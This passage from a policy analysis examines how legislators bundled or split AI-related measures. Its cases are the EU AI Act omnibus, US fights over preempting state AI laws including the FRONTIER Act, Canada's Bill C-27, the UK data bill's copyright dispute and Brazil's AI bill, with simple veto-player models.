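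The postponement stayed in the omnibus, and neither the Commission nor the legislators appear to have explained publicly why they did not separate it. Timing is one plausible reason. By mid-February the Council was less than a month from adopting its mandate, and a new bill would have had to start from the beginning.

But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiators could have done much the same thing without a new bill. After the talks failed in April, they could have cut the omnibus down to the dates and the ban and dealt with products later. The Council had no strong reason to refuse this, but the Parliament majority that wanted new product rules would have lost its leverage. Both sides may also have expected to agree within two weeks, which would have made a smaller bill seem unnecessary.

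DIGITALEUROPE's plan had a similar weakness. Without the deadline, its members would have had more time to argue for moving the sectoral laws, but the Council would have had less reason to listen. In the simple model, removing the deadline lowers c and lengthens the delay.

The Commission had already split its proposals, putting its changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules into a separate omnibus published on the same day. Parliament was still working on that bill when it approved the AI one in June. If the Commission had combined them, the argument over personal data might have held up the AI Act's new dates as well. The comparison is imperfect because only the AI bill had an August deadline.

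### A good settlement or only a quick one?

The omnibus's most urgent task was to change the dates before the old ones took effect. It did, but too late for companies to rely on it. After the April session, Casovan asked whether it was time to stop planning for an extension and treat the August deadline as real, and answered that it was complicated. Companies had to either prepare for August, spending money they could have spent later, or wait and risk being unprepared if the dates did not change.

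Few people praised the rest. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Their complaints are weak evidence of its quality, because the two groups wanted opposite things. Kai Zenner's criticism is more useful because he called the changes positive but still thought such "minor steps" would not solve the structural problems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and judges the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time.

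Parliament's votes suggest a similar lack of enthusiasm. Between the mandate in March and the final text in June, votes in favour fell from 569 to 423, while abstentions rose from 23 to 174 and votes against only from 45 to 57. Many members apparently disliked the deal but did not want to be responsible for missing the deadline.

This outcome fits DIGITALEUROPE's prediction that a bundled bill would bring a quick deal and a shallow reform. The deadline probably explains why the deal came in May and why it left so much to the Commission. There is weaker evidence that a slower negotiation would have produced better rules for medical devices, because the Council had opposed the broader change from the start and more time might not have changed its position.

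Haste had also helped cause the original problem. Isabelle Roccia of IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, wondered what the Act would have looked like if legislators had given themselves more time in 2024. They had set dates that the standards bodies then failed to meet, and the new dates depend on the same bodies. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that companies typically need at least twelve months to adapt after the EU recognises a standard. If the EU recognises a standard after 2 December 2026, companies will have less time than that before the first high-risk duties apply. If enough standards are late, legislators will face pressure to postpone the duties again, and anyone who still wants to move medical devices to Section B will be able to hold up another urgent bill.

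## Federal preemption of state AI laws in the US Congress

Several US states have regulated AI while Congress has not, so a federal bill that puts duties on AI companies has to settle whether those state laws stay in force. This conflict is between federal and state law, whereas EU negotiators were choosing between two EU laws to govern the AI in a machine. In 2025, Republicans tried to override the state laws by adding riders to two must-pass bills. In 2026, members of both parties drafted a 269-page AI bill and then a 74-page one. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026.

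### Ceilings and floors

A federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a federal floor lets them. Suppose a federal law gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident and one state requires a report within three. The state could enforce its three-day limit under a floor but not under a ceiling. A moratorium is more extreme than either, because it stops states from regulating and doesn't put a federal rule in place.

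A narrower bill still requires a choice about preemption. A bill only about incident reports would affect state rules on incident reports. If it didn't mention those rules, federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted, and judges would have to decide where they did. Preemption is therefore a cross-cutting issue. The main exceptions are measures that place no duties on companies, such as most of the AI provisions Congress has passed in defense bills.

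### The arguments for each

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so it can't easily follow fifty sets of rules on training and testing. The strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere had no vote on them. The number of state proposals adds to this worry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The count comes from CCIA, which represents tech companies. Its chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate is weak evidence because it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

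Another argument is that states lack the capacity to regulate the most advanced models. Bullock (2026) makes this argument in *Congress Should Do Something*, while opposing broad preemption. California's law on advanced models lets a company comply by publishing a safety plan that says very little, and Bullock gives xAI's plan as an example. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license the auditors and set minimum standards, but it could also do this under a floor, so the argument supports a federal law more than it supports a ceiling.

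The case for a federal ceiling therefore depends mainly on how burdensome differing state rules are. For the most advanced models, that burden still seems low, since Bullock describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. It would grow if the states' rules diverged.

Supporters of a floor worry that a ceiling would freeze the rules while the technology keeps changing. Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so a federal standard written in 2026 might still be in force, unchanged, when far more capable models need stricter rules. Congress can also copy rules that states have written. According to Bullock, the 269-page draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law. California might never have written those rules if Congress had imposed a ceiling a few years earlier.

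Federal regulators may also fail to enforce the rules they have. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Congress can reduce this risk without allowing stricter state laws by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, but the attorneys general could enforce only what Congress had written.

The argument for a floor seems stronger the more slowly Congress acts and the faster the technology changes. A ceiling is easier to justify when state rules contradict each other, or when the federal standard is strict and can be updated without a new act of Congress.

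### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress had already fought over preemption in two data privacy bills. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a delay, let people sue companies that broke the federal rules. These clauses formed a logroll, in which businesses would accept lawsuits in exchange for one national standard, and consumer advocates would give up state laws in exchange for the right to sue.

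Neither half satisfied everyone whose support the bill needed. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's privacy law, and it never reached the House floor. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, which also would have both preempted state laws and allowed private lawsuits. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed the lawsuits, and California officials opposed the preemption. In June the House drafters removed the bill's civil rights protections, apparently to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House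 Republican leaders still objected. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's vote minutes before it was due.

Near-unanimous committee support was not enough to pass the 2022 bill because the people who controlled the next steps objected. In 2024, the drafters removed a clause to please opponents and lost supporters instead. The main House AI bills of 2026 avoided the earlier dispute over private lawsuits by leaving enforcement to federal and state attorneys general. Preemption was still disputed, which suggests that it had been a separate obstacle.

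### Two riders, an executive order and a framework

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws offered defenders of those laws nothing in return. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senators can't filibuster this kind of bill, called a reconciliation bill, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

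Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz, who had championed it, voted to strike it after the deal collapsed. But supporters lacked even a simple majority, so the filibuster can't explain the defeat. The moratorium was also easy to separate from the rest of the bill, which the Senate passed the same day.

By November, Republicans were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws, which they now hoped to put in the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A letter to congressional leaders from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed any "sweeping moratorium" in that bill. Republicans dropped the idea in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state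 AI laws from defense bill*.

Congress then passed the defense bill without preemption. Supporters of a rider can use a must-pass bill as leverage only if they are willing to delay that bill, and few Republicans wanted to delay military spending or a tax cut over state AI laws.

President Donald Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but this one directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order was an attempt to change the reversion point, meaning the outcome if Congress reaches no deal. If courts are likely to strike down a state's law anyway, its defenders lose less by accepting a federal ceiling. But states kept legislating despite the threat. In 2026, Connecticut passed a broad AI law, which its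 governor signed even though CCIA had asked for a veto.

The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, favoured carrying out the framework through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

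Blackburn preferred a single package. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a draft that combined "one federal rulebook" with a duty of care for AI developers and rules to protect children from chatbots. It would also have phased out Section 230, which generally shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts. Blackburn had led the effort to strike the moratorium, so the draft suggests the senator objected less to preemption itself than to losing state protections without federal replacements. But including Section 230 added a dispute that Congress had failed to settle for years.

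### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its 45 sections covered subjects including workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have required companies developing the most advanced systems, known as frontier models, to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let licensed outside organisations assess how they handled catastrophic risks.

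In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It preserved state laws on how people use AI and general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability. Trahan's office wrote in an explanatory note that the time limit would force Congress to stay engaged with the subject. Bullock describes the draft as a genuine compromise. Obernolte accepted federal duties that the moratorium had lacked, and Trahan, who had favoured stronger oversight, accepted broad preemption.

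The two sides disagreed about which state laws the clause would displace. Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Bullock expects courts to go further, because they would consider what a state law does in practice rather than what it is called. When federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, California instead banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses' operations. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be displaced if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

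Bullock called the draft's federal safety rules the best yet proposed but judged that the bill as written would do more harm than good. Much of the criticism from safety and consumer groups also focused on preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would replace today's floor with "a federal ceiling" and keep states from responding to new harms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

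The draft also included disputed provisions unrelated to preemption. One would have renewed until 2035 a law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information on cyber threats. Roll Call reports that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had already held up a long renewal of that law. In a single broad bill, this dispute might also have delayed frontier safety rules.

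### What splitting the draft changed

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill is a revised version of the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. It omits the draft's provisions on workforce training, AI literacy and the cyber-threat law.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on companies that have earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development within three years. An independent organisation would have to assess their safety practices at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up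 to 45 days.

The preemption dispute continued in the frontier bill, but over a narrower set of state laws. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from harm by AI systems, and set conditions for their own purchases. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause limits preemption to the subjects the bill regulates. California's rules on training data would probably survive because they aren't about catastrophic risk.

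Narrowing the bill made it easier to defend narrower preemption of state law. Supporters of a broad AI bill can argue that one federal rulebook should replace all state AI laws. It is hard to justify displacing a state's deepfake rules with a bill that only covers audits of a few companies.

Some objections disappeared with the change. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it meaningfully better than the draft. In August, Trahan announced the backing of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. These endorsements fit the view that the groups had wanted the federal safety rules all along and objected mainly to preempting state laws in exchange for them.

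The split also had drawbacks. The preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years, but the July text sets no end date. By Fearon's reasoning, this gives each side reason to fight longer over the terms. The June draft protected whistleblowers from retaliation, although Bullock considered the protection inadequate. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, and says preemption remains a concern.

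Another problem is that California could lose its power to enforce safety-plan duties months before similar federal duties began. Companies would have a year after enactment to publish their plans, but nothing in section 9 delays the preemption of state law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill overall, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

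On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would survive. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

| Version | State laws displaced | How long |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model | Three years |
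| July bill | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date |
| November outline | Laws in the July bill's three areas, unless they are more protective than the federal rules | Full text not yet published |

Under a federal floor, courts must decide whether a state's rule protects people at least as well as the federal one, which can be difficult. For example, if a state required a short incident report within a day and federal law required a detailed one within two weeks, lawyers could argue about which protects people better.

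### What divided the senators

The Senate worked on a different bill. Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

US senators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask companies for proof and send government auditors to test their products, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The same part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their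 own laws on certain risks.

The reported disputes were over safety rules and testing rather than this last provision. A day after the optimistic report, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the safety rules should go. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the main fight was over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz publicly described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

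Preemption may still have mattered indirectly. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed displacing state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). For a senator with that view, preemption and federal testing are a single question, because stronger testing would make the loss of state laws easier to accept. But Cantwell was not part of the negotiations at that point, so her condition can't by itself explain why Cruz and Klobuchar failed to agree.

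By 16 September, Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and expected any committee vote to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The available evidence suggests that the dispute is about the strength of federal oversight, and that preemption is a related question of uncertain importance.

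Other objections might have stopped a deal even if Congress had settled the dispute over state laws. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax" and suggested that existing powers were enough.

### Would the compromises get past the vetoes?

Since 2025, supporters of preemption have tried three ways of making it acceptable: time limits, carve-outs and a floor. To see how these differ, suppose A and B are again the two veto players. A values a permanent ceiling at 4 and the federal safety duties at −1. B values the duties at 4 and a permanent ceiling at −6. If no bill passes, state laws stay as they are, which both value at 0.

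| Bill | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal duties | 4 | −6 | B vetoes |
| Safety duties and a permanent ceiling | −1 + 4 = 3 | 4 − 6 = −2 | B vetoes |
| Safety duties and a three-year ceiling worth half as much | −1 + 2 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Passes |
| Safety duties and a permanent ceiling with carve-outs | −1 + 2 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Passes |
| Safety duties and a floor | −1 | 4 | A vetoes |

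The time limit helps only if B believes it will hold. If Congress made the ceiling permanent after three years, B would lose the full 6, so B should reject the bill if the chance of that is more than one in three. A discouraging precedent is the three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, which Congress passed in 1998, kept extending, and made permanent in 2016.

A and B may also disagree about how likely an extension is. If A expects one and B doesn't, the bill becomes easier to pass because the limit appeals to both, even though one of them is overestimating its value.

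Carve-outs help most when they exempt laws that B values highly and A can accept. In the example, they cut B's loss by two-thirds and A's gain by only half. Child safety laws plausibly fit this description, because parents' groups have political influence and frontier developers' main complaints concern other rules. Delaying preemption until the federal duties begin could have a similar effect, since it would burden developers little and remove a real worry for the states. However, courts decide how far a carve-out extends, which is a weakness, as the dispute over the June draft showed.

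The floor is the best result for B and the only one of the three compromises that A rejects. A had accepted the safety duties in return for a ceiling, which it would lose under a floor. More state laws would make a ceiling more valuable to A, but they would not make A more willing to accept a floor, because the bill would leave those laws in place.

A floor could pass if A came to want the federal duties themselves. Raising A's value for them from −1 to +1 would be enough. A serious AI accident or fear of improvised federal action might have that effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the July bill, the emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent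 catastrophic risk. Developers might accept a federal law for that protection even if state laws survived, though a president might not welcome the limit.

The example assumes that only A and B need to agree. If so, the July bill should have had a good chance, because it had carve-outs and sponsors from both parties. Yet by mid-September, according to Roll Call, no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. Either B's losses were larger than the sponsors thought, or the Speaker and the president would have blocked the bill even without the preemption dispute.

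Democrats are due to take control of the House in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. The new majority will choose which version the House votes on, but the bill will still need Trump's signature and, usually, 60 votes in the Senate. In the example, B would now write the proposal and A would keep a veto. B would prefer a floor but couldn't pass one. If the ceiling's value were spread evenly over the three years, B could offer slightly more than 18 months of it, which is just enough for A to accept. Democrats would then get their safety duties in exchange for a ceiling about half as long as the one in the June draft, if the president wants a ceiling enough to sign any AI safety law.

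## Disputes over copyright and privacy inside broader bills

The fight over preemption was about AI laws themselves, but other disputes come from older fields such as copyright. Campaigners in these fields often have no bill of their own that is likely to pass, so they attach their demands to one that is.

A demand can move through several bills. In Brazil, a bill to update copyright law for the internet has been pending since 2019. Congresso em Foco's *PL dos direitos autorais ganha novo fôlego e pode ser votado* reported that the bill had absorbed passages split off from a fake news bill that faced more resistance. In December 2024, the Senate also added rules on paying authors and artists to a broad AI bill.

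A new issue brings in people who may care little about the rest of the bill. Suppose the safety provisions would pass on their own, and a veto player, D, cares only about copyright. D loses nothing if the safety provisions come a year late, so D can outlast their supporters in a war of attrition. The copyright clause can also turn another veto player, E, who had supported the bill, against it, just as A's clause turned B against the earlier safety bill. The bill then stalls because D insists on the clause and E refuses to accept it.

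### Canada: privacy, a tribunal and AI in one bill

In Canada, the government itself combined privacy and AI in one bill. Bill C-27 of June 2022 had three parts, according to Mondaq. Part 1 was a new privacy law for businesses, and Part 2 created a tribunal to hear appeals in privacy cases. Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have been Canada's first broad AI law.

Opposition parties objected to a single vote on all three parts. The New Democratic Party asked the Speaker of the House of Commons to apply Standing Order 69.1. This rule lets the Speaker divide the vote on a government bill that changes several acts if no common element connects its provisions or if it links unrelated matters (parliamentary debates republished on openparliament.ca, 2022). Another MP agreed that the minister's powers under the AI part were unrelated to those under the privacy parts. In November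 2022, the Speaker allowed a separate vote on the AI part.

On 24 April 2023, the House approved the privacy and tribunal parts of Bill C-27 by 205 votes to 109, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The AI part passed by 203 to 112, with only Conservatives voting against it, according to openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27*.

Separate votes are an easy way to split a bill, because nobody has to draft or introduce a second one. They can save the popular part of a bill when the unpopular part would lose on its own, but they can also break up a logroll. In the earlier example, mandatory testing and research money would both have lost in separate votes. In Canada, separate votes changed little because both parts had almost the same majority.

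The rule also divides only the votes and leaves the committee's work between them undivided. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, told the House that the Speaker's ruling was not "good enough" (openparliament.ca, 2022). She doubted that the committee could set other witnesses aside and concentrate on AI.

The committee then had to study a bill that the government was still changing. The minister described planned amendments in a letter, but one MP complained that witnesses needed the actual wording to judge them, according to openparliament.ca.

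In November 2023, May 2024 and December 2024, MPs debated motions to split C-27 into separate bills. Conservatives called the AI part weak and outdated and warned that it could delay the privacy reforms, according to openparliament.ca (2023). When the Conservatives moved to divide the bill into three, the governing Liberals called the motion a filibuster. The Liberals had some basis for their suspicion, as one of them had complained early in the committee's work on the text of spending more than 15 minutes on whether to call a schedule "Schedule 1" or "Schedule".

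MPs criticised the AI part heavily, but the committee got stuck on the tribunal. On 26 September 2024, Liberal member Ryan Turnbull told the committee that it had worked productively until it reached the tribunal, and that "we've reached an impasse", according to openparliament.ca. He denied filibustering and said that members of all parties had simply been asking officials for clarity. Committees normally take a bill's clauses in order, so the members had probably not begun voting on the AI part.

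One proposal that month was for the committee to set the bill aside for other studies, then work only on the bill from 21 October until it was finished. The committee still had not finished in January 2025, when the government had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and the bill lapsed.

Cutting the AI part would therefore have left the immediate dispute in place. The tribunal was part of the system for enforcing the privacy law, so the disagreement involved both Parts 1 and 2. The AI part probably slowed the bill, because it needed its own witnesses and gave the Conservatives a reason to keep proposing a split. But an earlier privacy bill, C-11 of 2020, had no AI part and also died before passing, although an election cut it short.

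The government's third attempt drops both the tribunal and the AI part. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026) reports that the bill creates a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, but no tribunal. DLA Piper (2026) calls the bill "narrower and more focused" than C-27.

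The new bill, C-36, suggests that the government came to think it could remove both disputed parts. The bill revives privacy reform but contains no successor to the AI part, whose safety provisions had depended on being in the same bill as the privacy law. Ministers had a strong reason to put privacy first, because Canada's privacy law for businesses is more than 25 years old, as the Government of Canada (2026) pointed out when it introduced C-36.

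### The United Kingdom: copyright in a data bill

Britain relies mainly on existing sector regulators to oversee AI, so campaigners for copyright rules had no government AI bill to amend. They tried instead to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had introduced in October 2024 to reform data protection and related rules. BCLP's *Getting the balance right?* (2025) describes amendments that would have made AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used for training and let the data protection regulator enforce this. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, led the campaign, with support from musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa.

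Both Houses of Parliament must agree on a bill's wording, so they send disputed amendments back and forth. This process is known as ping-pong. The Data (Use and Access) Bill went through nine rounds, according to Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary "ping-pong"* (2025). The main steps in 2025 were as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government removed the Lords' copyright amendments in a Commons committee |
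| 12 May | The Lords added a new version, amendment 49B |
| 3 June | The Commons rejected a later version, amendment 49F, by 317 votes to 185 |
| 4 June | The Lords insisted on 49F |
| 10 June | The Commons offered reports on AI and copyright instead |
| 11 June | The Lords accepted |
| 19 June | The bill became law |

Ministers had removed one version of the amendment by invoking financial privilege, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues*. Financial privilege is the Commons' right to the final say on public money. By convention, the Lords don't insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on this ground, but they can propose a different one. Kidron's supporters continued the dispute by changing the wording. The Commons again objected to the cost when it rejected amendment 49F, according to a summary by the MP Vaz (2025).

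The Lords had more power over this bill than over most because it started there. The Parliament Acts usually let the Commons override the Lords after about a year, but they don't cover bills that start in the Lords. If each House had insisted on its position, the whole bill would have failed.

Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) records that on 4 June a minister reminded the Lords what would be lost if the bill failed, including help for bereaved parents, new offences for sexual deepfakes and data-sharing schemes such as open banking. The minister also argued that the bill did not weaken copyright law. The Lords still held to their position, but gave way a week later.

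They got a small concession. The government promised its reports within nine months instead of twelve, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*. It had to assess the economic impact of its options, report on the use of copyright works to develop AI, and publish a progress statement within six months.

Copyright was clearly the obstacle in the final weeks, since it was the last open issue and the bill became law eight days after the Lords dropped their amendment. But the exchanges between the Houses lasted only five weeks, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025). Much like B in the earlier hostage example, the Lords hoped to get more by delaying a bill that most of them seemed to want. The government could hold out because it had a safe majority in the Commons and the Lords were unwilling to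 let the bill fail.

The Commons had argued that copyright duties belonged in other AI legislation, according to IAPP's *UK Parliament advances Data Use and Access Bill, awaits Royal Assent*. The Act required the government to report by March 2026, but not to propose a law. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced an AI bill that could include such duties. Separating the issue let the data bill pass but gave copyright holders no date for a decision on their demands.

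### Brazil: copyright payments in an AI bill

Brazil's comprehensive AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, classifies AI systems by risk, gives the data protection authority a central role in enforcement and sets fines of up to 50 million reais, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*.

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the bill's five articles on copyright. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they have used. Article 63 lets research institutions, museums, libraries and similar bodies use works without paying if the use is non-commercial and they obtained the works lawfully. For other uses, Article 64 lets copyright holders forbid training on their works, and Article 65 requires AI companies to pay for the works they use. Article 66 protects people's rights over their image and voice.

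The text doesn't set a price, so copyright holders can negotiate one individually or through collective bodies. The payment must reflect factors such as the AI company's size and whether its products compete with the original works. Foreigners living abroad qualify for payment only if their own country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

The Senate had cut several other disputed provisions to get the bill through. In November 2024, its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed worker protections at the request of the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Legislators also disagreed about rules on disinformation, and Brasil de Fato reports that Gomes removed some passages in a deal between government and opposition. The deal let a committee approve the bill on 5 December without a recorded vote, and the full Senate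 passed it five days later. The copyright rules stayed in after a campaign by artists led by the singer Marisa Monte.

The senators had treated these disputes as separable, but their agreement didn't bind the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which had its own members and lobbyists to satisfy.

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee in April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, but progress then slowed. In December 2025, a coalition of civil society groups asked Ribeiro to publish the revised text, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025). Interspace Music's *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data* (2026) cites an August report by the public news agency Agência Brasil that the committee had not met since November 2025.

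Industry groups, including the Brazilian Software Association, wanted Congress either to remove the copyright rules or to adopt the EU's approach. Under EU law, companies can generally train commercial models on works they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder opts out. The groups argue that if training in Brazil costs more, companies will train models abroad and sell the products in Brazil.

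The objection is serious, partly because the Senate's text may not cover training abroad. Slides from an August 2026 hearing, published by the Senado Federal, list concerns raised in the Chamber, including that copyright holders might have no right to payment for training outside Brazil. A company could then avoid paying by training its models abroad, and Brazil would lose the investment without gaining much for its artists. Another concern was that the money might not reach individual creators.

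By July, deputies were discussing whether to delete some or all of the copyright rules, according to Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian bar institute and opposed the idea. In May, a coalition of music, publishing and journalism organisations had asked the special committee to keep the rules.

It is harder to show that copyright caused the delay. When Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed a vote on 9 June, he gave other reasons: Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The following month, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. A disagreement about copyright could explain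 both the unfinished report and the need for talks, but so could an election year. By October, the Chamber had also attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

After the elections, a court ruling gave supporters of payment new momentum. On 3 November 2026, a São Paulo court barred Meta from using Brazilian news organisations' material without permission and threatened fines of a million reais a day. Meta had planned to require the organisations to give it unrestricted access to their content, including for AI training, as a condition of using its platforms.

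The ruling also changed the reversion point, which is the outcome if Congress passes nothing. News publishers now have some protection without a new law, so they have less reason to accept a weak payment rule. AI companies have more reason to want a law, since they may prefer a negotiated payment to a series of court orders. But the ruling covers only one company and one group of publishers, and musicians or novelists can't count on the same result.

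Three days later, Grupo de Diarios América's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego* reported that the bill was ready for a vote by the full Chamber. Ribeiro intended to strengthen the copyright rules by requiring payment at every stage of development, including training. He was due to meet Gomes the following week to agree on a text that both houses could accept. One party leader wanted a vote before the end of the year. In early November 2026, almost two years after the Senate had passed the bill, the Chamber had still not voted on it.

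### Would cutting the issue have saved the bill?

All three governments could have written a workable bill without the AI or copyright rules that fell outside its original subject. It is harder to tell whether enough legislators would have voted for what was left.

| | Canada, C-27 | United Kingdom, data bill | Brazil, AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added issue | AI rules in a privacy bill | Copyright in a data bill | Copyright in an AI bill |
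| Was it separable? | Yes, but the tribunal dispute would have remained | Yes | Yes |
| Who gained from keeping it in? | The government, which needed only one bill | Copyright holders | Copyright holders and the president's government |
| Would cutting it have lost needed votes? | Probably not | No | Quite possibly |

Canada's separate votes are the best evidence on this question because they measured support for each part of the bill. The privacy and tribunal parts won 205 votes without the AI part, so the government didn't need the AI rules to attract a majority. Combining them mainly helped the government by letting the AI rules move along with a privacy reform that many MPs thought overdue, but the committee's impasse then held up both.

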